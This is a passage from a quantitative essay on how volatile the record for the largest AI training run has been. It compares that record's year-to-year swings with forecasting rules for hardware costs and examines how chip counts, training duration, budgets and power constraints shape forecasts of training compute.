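| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero (older estimate) | 2 × 10^23 | 23.30 | 1.48 | +0.99 |
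| 2018 | AlphaGo Zero | 2 × 10^23 | 23.30 | 0 | −0.49 |
| 2019 | AlphaGo Zero | 2 × 10^23 | 23.30 | 0 | −0.49 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 23.48 | 0.18 | −0.31 |
| 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.6 × 10^23 | 23.93 | 0.46 | −0.03 |
| 2022 | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 24.40 | 0.46 | −0.02 |
| 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 25.70 | 1.30 | +0.81 |
| 2024 | Gemini Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 25.70 | 0 | −0.49 |
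| 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 26.70 | 1.00 | +0.51 |
| 2026 (provisional) | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 26.70 | 0 | −0.49 |

The average change is (26.70 − 21.82) / 10 = 0.49 OOM a year. In natural logs, μ is 1.12, which means the record grew 3.1x a year. The squares of the numbers in the last column add up to 2.96, so

K = 2.303 × √(2.96 / 9) = 1.32.

A typical year's growth therefore differs from the average by a factor of e^1.32, or 3.7. Without the provisional 2026 figure, average growth rises to 3.5x a year, but K barely changes (1.34).

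Ten changes are too few to measure K precisely. If the changes were independent and normally distributed, the 95% interval for K would run from about 0.9 to 2.4, or 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the changes are far from normally distributed, with four of the ten equal to zero and three at least one OOM.

The Go systems matter less here than they do for scatter. Without them, the record at the end of 2017, 2018 and 2019 must have been somewhere between GNMT and GPT-3. K would be lowest, at 0.92, if the record rose evenly over those years, and highest, at 1.43, if the whole rise came in one year. Even the lowest value means the record is volatile without the Go systems.

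K also depends on when in the year the record is taken. Since 2020, the December records give a K of 1.21, while the end-of-June records give 1.05 because the jumps to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra then fall in different years. The June figure also depends on the estimate for Grok 3, which is 4.64 × 10^26 FLOP in *Compute-intensive models*, a list of large training runs, but 3.5 × 10^26 in Epoch AI's table of training clusters. With the lower estimate, K is 0.95. The December figure doesn't depend on the Grok 3 estimate because Grok 4 had overtaken Grok 3 by the end of 2025.

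### The middle of the top ten

The median compute of the ten largest models released each year should be less sensitive to a single project. No published table appears to list the ten largest for every year, but analysts could compile one from the file of frontier models that accompanies Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, take the median log compute for each year, and calculate μ and K as above.

Epoch's trend for frontier models suggests a μ of about 1.44, or growth of 4.2x a year. Even if growth were perfectly steady, K would be about 0.6 to 1.0, because a different set of models appears every year. The median of ten normally distributed values has a standard deviation 0.37 times that of the individual values, so a scatter of 0.5 to 0.8 OOM would move each year's median by 0.19 to 0.30 OOM. The change from one year to the next involves two medians, so its standard deviation is √2 times as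 large, or 0.26 to 0.42 OOM, which is 0.6 to 1.0 in natural logs.

A median of ten would therefore look several times as volatile as transistor costs even if the underlying trend never varied. An analyst would have to subtract this sampling variance from K² before comparing the result with hardware, and with a decade of data, little might remain after the subtraction.

The second-largest known run at the end of each year provides a rough check with real data. In 2021 its compute must have been between that of GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG. In 2022 it was about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, since PaLM and GPT-3.5 have nearly equal estimates. The second-largest run was GPT-4 in 2023, Llama 3.1-405B in 2024 (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI), and Grok 3 in 2025. These figures give growth of roughly 5x to 6x a year and a K of 0.82 to 0.89, compared with 1.33 for the record over the same four years.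 The second-largest run seems steadier, but with only four annual changes, the interval for K runs from 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate.

### Comparison with the hardware rules

We can apply Farmer and Lafond's two rules for K to training compute by treating its growth rate as the rate of improvement. At 4.2x a year, the rate is ln 4.2 = 1.44. The straight-line rule then gives

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × 1.44 = 1.11,

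and the log-log rule gives

K = 0.51 × 1.44^0.72 = 0.66.

Both results are extrapolations, since even DNA sequencing improved at a rate of only 0.84. Leaving DNA sequencing out of the straight-line fit lowers the fit's prediction to 0.85.

The measured K of 1.32 is above both predictions. The straight-line prediction is well within the measured value's interval, while the log-log prediction is below it. However, the smoothest possible series without the Go systems has an interval of about 0.6 to 1.7, which includes both predictions. The record could therefore be about as volatile as a hardware technology that improved this quickly, or twice as volatile.

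Even if training compute fit a hardware rule, that would be weak evidence that the same process drives both. A K of about 0.9 could come from lasting shocks, as in a random walk, or from sampling a few large projects scattered around a smooth trend. To tell these apart, we need to know whether compute returns to the trend after a shock.

### Whether departures fade

No published study appears to have tested whether shocks to training compute persist or fade. Epoch's tests for breaks compare trend lines and treat the models' residuals as independent, so they assume that shocks fade. The standard tests for a random walk work poorly even on Farmer and Lafond's cost series, most of which are longer than the series of year-end compute records.

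The two largest departures in the record's history give conflicting evidence on whether departures fade. AlphaGo Zero was 1.45 OOM above the line through GPT-3, and the excess was gone when GPT-3 appeared 2.6 years later. In a random walk with a K of 0.66 to 1.11, growth over 2.6 years has a standard deviation of 0.46 to 0.78 OOM, so growth 1.45 OOM below trend would be a shock of two to three standard deviations. That suggests the excess faded. But AlphaGo Zero stands out as a case to examine only because it was so extreme, and the line passes through GPT-3 by construction, so GPT-3 couldn't have had a residual. The record-holder also changed from a game-playing system to a language model, which makes it less clear that a single process was returning to its trend.

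The slowdown around 2018, by contrast, has lasted. If compute had kept growing 6.9x a year instead of 4.2x, it would have gained an extra 0.22 OOM a year, or a factor of about 50 over eight years. It has not begun to return to that faster path. This is evidence against a single fixed line, but it doesn't fit the simple random walk either, because average growth seems to have changed. Fitting a straight line through such a change can also make fading shocks look permanent.

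A more systematic test is the correlation between successive yearly changes in the record. It should be −0.5 if all shocks fade within a year, and about −0.1 in a sample this small if all of them last. In the table above it is −0.34, with a standard error of about 0.3, which is consistent with both. The correlation of +0.45 that best matched the hardware forecasts looks less likely, since big jumps in the record have tended to precede flat years.

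Errors in the estimates would also lower the correlation. For instance, if Epoch has overestimated Gemini Ultra's compute, growth looks too fast in 2023 and too slow in 2025, just as it would if a real shock had faded. Better estimates could make the record look more like a random walk.

The evidence is fragile because the comparison between one-year and two-year changes depends on which years are included. In a random walk, the variance of two-year changes should be twice that of one-year changes. If shocks around a fixed line fade within a year, the two variances should be equal. Dividing 2016 to 2026 into five two-year periods gives a variance of 0.25 OOM², compared with 0.33 for one-year changes, which suggests that shocks fade. But from the end of 2017 to 2025, the two-year variance is 0.54 and the one-year variance is 0.24, which suggests a random walk. The difference comes largely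 from whether the sample includes the jump to AlphaGo Zero.

The records since GPT-3 allow a small version of Farmer and Lafond's forecasting test. The random-walk forecast starts from the latest year-end record and multiplies it by 4.2 for each year ahead. The fixed-line forecast uses the 4.2x-a-year line through GPT-3, lowered by the average shortfall of the year-end records known at the time of the forecast. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for records up to 2026.

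| Forecast | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Factor of 3.1 | Factor of 2.1 |
| Fixed line | Factor of 2.1 | Factor of 2.1 |

The fixed line forecasts more accurately over one year, and the two methods tie over two. The random walk's errors also shrink as the horizon lengthens, though they should grow if shocks last. These results favor fading shocks, but there are only six one-year forecasts and five two-year ones, and both methods benefit from using a growth rate that Epoch estimated later.

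Ten annual changes were unlikely to settle the question. Even in the easiest case, where shocks either fade completely or last forever, the correlation test would need about 26 annual changes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Monthly data wouldn't help much, because most months have no new record. The test needs more years of data, and growth may well change again before they are available.

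### What each reading implies for forecasts

For a random walk with ten past changes, the error formula gives a forecast two years ahead a variance of K² × (2 + 4/10). The standard deviation is 1.02 using K from the log-log rule and 1.72 using K from the straight-line rule, which correspond to factors of 2.8 and 5.6 in either direction.

Around a fixed line, the width of the forecast range is the same at every horizon. Since 2020, the year-end record has averaged 0.49 orders of magnitude (OOM) below the line through GPT-3, with a standard deviation of 0.29 OOM, or a factor of 2.0. The table compares the ranges at one standard deviation.

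| Model | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, K = 0.66 | Factor of 2.0 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| Random walk, K = 1.11 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 21 |
| Random walk, K = 1.32 (measured) | 4.0 | 7.7 | 37 |
| Fixed line | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The last row leaves out uncertainty about the trend line. This uncertainty adds little over two years, but a change in slope like the one in 2018 would quickly make a factor-of-two range far too narrow.

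The row for the measured K also somewhat understates the error. When K is estimated from the same m changes, Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 9/7 for ten changes. This raises the two-year factor from 7.7 to about ten.

The central forecasts differ too. Suppose Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is still the largest known run at the end of 2026. A random walk with growth of 4.2x a year then reaches 8.8 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2028. With the straight-line rule's K, the range at one standard deviation is 1.6 × 10^27 to 4.9 × 10^28. In the fixed-line forecast, the record makes up some of its current shortfall and reaches 2.2 × 10^28, with a range of 1.1 × 10^28 to 4.3 × 10^28. That central forecast would require the record to grow 6.6x a year.

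The compute record can't fall, so the lower limit of a random-walk range should be the existing record. With the measured K and Student's t distribution, a 95% range for the end of 2028 would extend below 10^26 FLOP, although training Grok 4 already took more than that. A better model would assign some probability to no new record and the rest to jumps of various sizes.

An earlier public forecast shows how much timing matters. In April 2024, Epoch AI wrote that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year if compute kept growing 4x a year. Growth at that rate from Gemini Ultra would reach the threshold in June 2024. The first known model above it, Grok 3, arrived about eight months later, in February 2025, and used more than four times the threshold. Epoch AI's later projections to 2030 use conservative, median and aggressive scenarios that differ partly in how much is invested in the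 largest training run, so their ranges depend on judgments about spending instead of a measured K.

### Chips, training time and chip speed

Unlike transistor costs, a training run's compute depends on how many chips the developer uses and how long they run. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to these two factors and to chip speed for frontier models since 2018. The last column of the table is an additional calculation of each factor's share of total growth on a log scale.

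| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |

Multiplying the three growth rates gives 3.6x a year, below the 4.17x that Epoch measured directly, because missing data means each rate is based on a different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27x a year, close to the direct estimate. Utilization also appears to have risen, by about 1.1x a year, but Epoch left it out because it had figures for only 22 models.

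The split changed little when Epoch used the top five or 15 models instead of the top ten, although the number of chips accounted for 48% of growth in the top five, compared with 40% in the top ten. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the estimated growth in chip speed to 1.6x a year.

So only about a quarter of the growth comes from the kind of progress that hardware series measure. That progress could account for an even smaller share of the volatility. If chip speed were as volatile as transistor or DRAM costs (K of 0.24 to 0.38) and varied independently of the other factors, it would account for 3% to 8% of the variance in the record's annual changes.

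Chip counts for the record holders support this. The next table takes its chip counts from Epoch AI's table of training clusters. Compute per chip combines chip speed, utilization and training time.

| Year-end record | Compute | Number of chips | Compute per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2022 (Megatron-Turing NLG to PaLM) | 2.9x | 1.4x | 2.1x |
| 2022 to 2023 (PaLM to Gemini Ultra) | 20x | 9.3x | 2.2x |
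| 2023 to 2024 (no change) | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 2024 to 2025 (Gemini Ultra to Grok 4) | 10x | 3.5x | 2.9x |
| K | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The number of chips alone accounts for 57% of the variance in compute, and compute per chip accounts for 11%. The remaining third or so comes from the two rising together. Google used more than nine times as many chips for Gemini Ultra as it had for PaLM 20 months earlier, and no plausible improvement in chips could have produced a comparable jump. Four changes are too few to give precise percentages, but they suggest that the record is volatile mainly because developers add chips in large steps.

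### Budgets

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated what 45 frontier models cost to train. They spread the price of the hardware over its useful life, counted the share for the hours each model used, and added the cost of energy. By this measure, costs have grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high but grew at a similar rate, 2.6x a year.

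Spending grows 2.4x a year, which accounts for 61% of the growth in frontier compute on a log scale (ln 2.4 / ln 4.2). The rest comes from the falling cost of computation, so spending contributes more than hardware progress.

Costs also scatter around their trend about as widely as compute does. The fit has an R² of 0.61, which implies a scatter of roughly 0.75 OOM if releases were evenly spaced, compared with 0.73 OOM for frontier compute without the Go systems. Cottier and colleagues estimate that their cost figures for GPU-trained models are accurate to within a factor of three or four at 90% confidence. Such errors would explain only about a fifth of the variance around the cost trend, so the departures from the compute trend could mostly reflect differences in how much developers chose to spend. This isn't independent confirmation, though, because the cost estimates start from the same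 chip-hours as many of the compute estimates.

Whether a change in spending lasts depends on what the developer bought. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run accounted for $40 million in hardware and energy costs, but that acquiring the hardware cost $800 million. A company that has spent $800 million on a cluster will still have it the following year, so one large purchase can raise the compute of several later models, which would make shocks last. If a developer instead uses an existing cluster for one unusually large project and then assigns the chips to something else, the shock fades.

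AlphaGo Zero may have been a project of the second kind, but its cost is very uncertain. Cottier and colleagues estimate $600,000, while Sevilla and colleagues cited an estimate of $35 million. The gap may partly reflect whether the estimates include the computation for self-play games. At the lower cost, AlphaGo Zero would hardly count as a departure in spending.

Money for training can also arrive in large amounts at irregular times. Sevilla and colleagues mention $500 million in cloud credits that Microsoft gave OpenAI. If those credits had been OpenAI's whole computing budget, they would have capped the size of its training runs until the next deal.

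None of this has a close equivalent in transistor manufacturing. Once engineers find a cheaper way to make transistors, they can keep using it, so progress accumulates and a random walk is a natural model. The cost of transistors also reflects the work of a whole industry, in which one company's delay has a limited effect, whereas the largest training run is a single project. Its developer can postpone it, make it smaller or build a different kind of model, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-5. But budgets usually start from the previous year's and depend on revenue, which would make some changes in spending persist. Training compute therefore probably has both temporary and lasting shocks.

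We can roughly estimate the mixture from the year-end records. If each record is the sum of a random walk and a temporary departure that disappears within a year, the correlation of −0.34 implies that lasting shocks make up about a third of the variance in annual changes. Their K would be 0.75, between the two hardware predictions of 0.66 and 1.11. But the standard error of the correlation is so large that lasting shocks could account for anywhere from none to all of the variance.

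### Limits on run length and cluster size

Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in compute, but there is an economic reason to expect them to stop getting longer. A developer that waits before starting can use better chips and algorithms. If a run takes too long, a shorter one that starts later and finishes on the same day will produce a better model.

The best length follows from a simple calculation. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate of g a year. A run that lasts L years and ends on a fixed date had to start L years earlier, with technology worse by a factor of e^(−gL). Its effective compute is therefore proportional to

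L × e^(−gL),

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware price-performance by 1.35. Together that is a factor of 4.05, so g = ln 4.05 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch's median estimate, which has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Training time for leading language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020. At that rate, Epoch expects runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in frontier compute would fall from 4.2x to about 3x a year. Compute would fall further below the old trend by 0.15 orders of magnitude each year, and a forecaster still using that trend would mistake the shortfall for a series of unusually small models.

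Developers could respond by adding chips faster, including during a run, or by spreading training across more data centers. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that the computing power in frontier runs (chip speed times number of chips) grows 2.4x a year, compared with 2.3x for the world's stock of Nvidia chips. The largest runs can grow faster than the total only by taking an increasing share of it, which can't continue indefinitely.

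More recent sales figures point to a similar limit. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If training runs stopped getting longer and the largest run kept a constant share of new chips, its compute would also grow about 2.5x a year and fall behind the 4.2x line by 0.23 OOM a year. After three years, the gap would be 0.68 OOM, as large as the scatter among recent frontier models.

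Electricity could also slow the expansion of clusters. According to the September 2025 edition of Epoch AI's page on its model database, the power needed to train frontier models doubles every year, while compute grows about 4x. Longer runs explain part of this gap, because training for longer allows more computation at the same power. Once run length stops growing, keeping compute growing at its current rate would require power to grow about 2.8x a year, unless chip efficiency improves faster.
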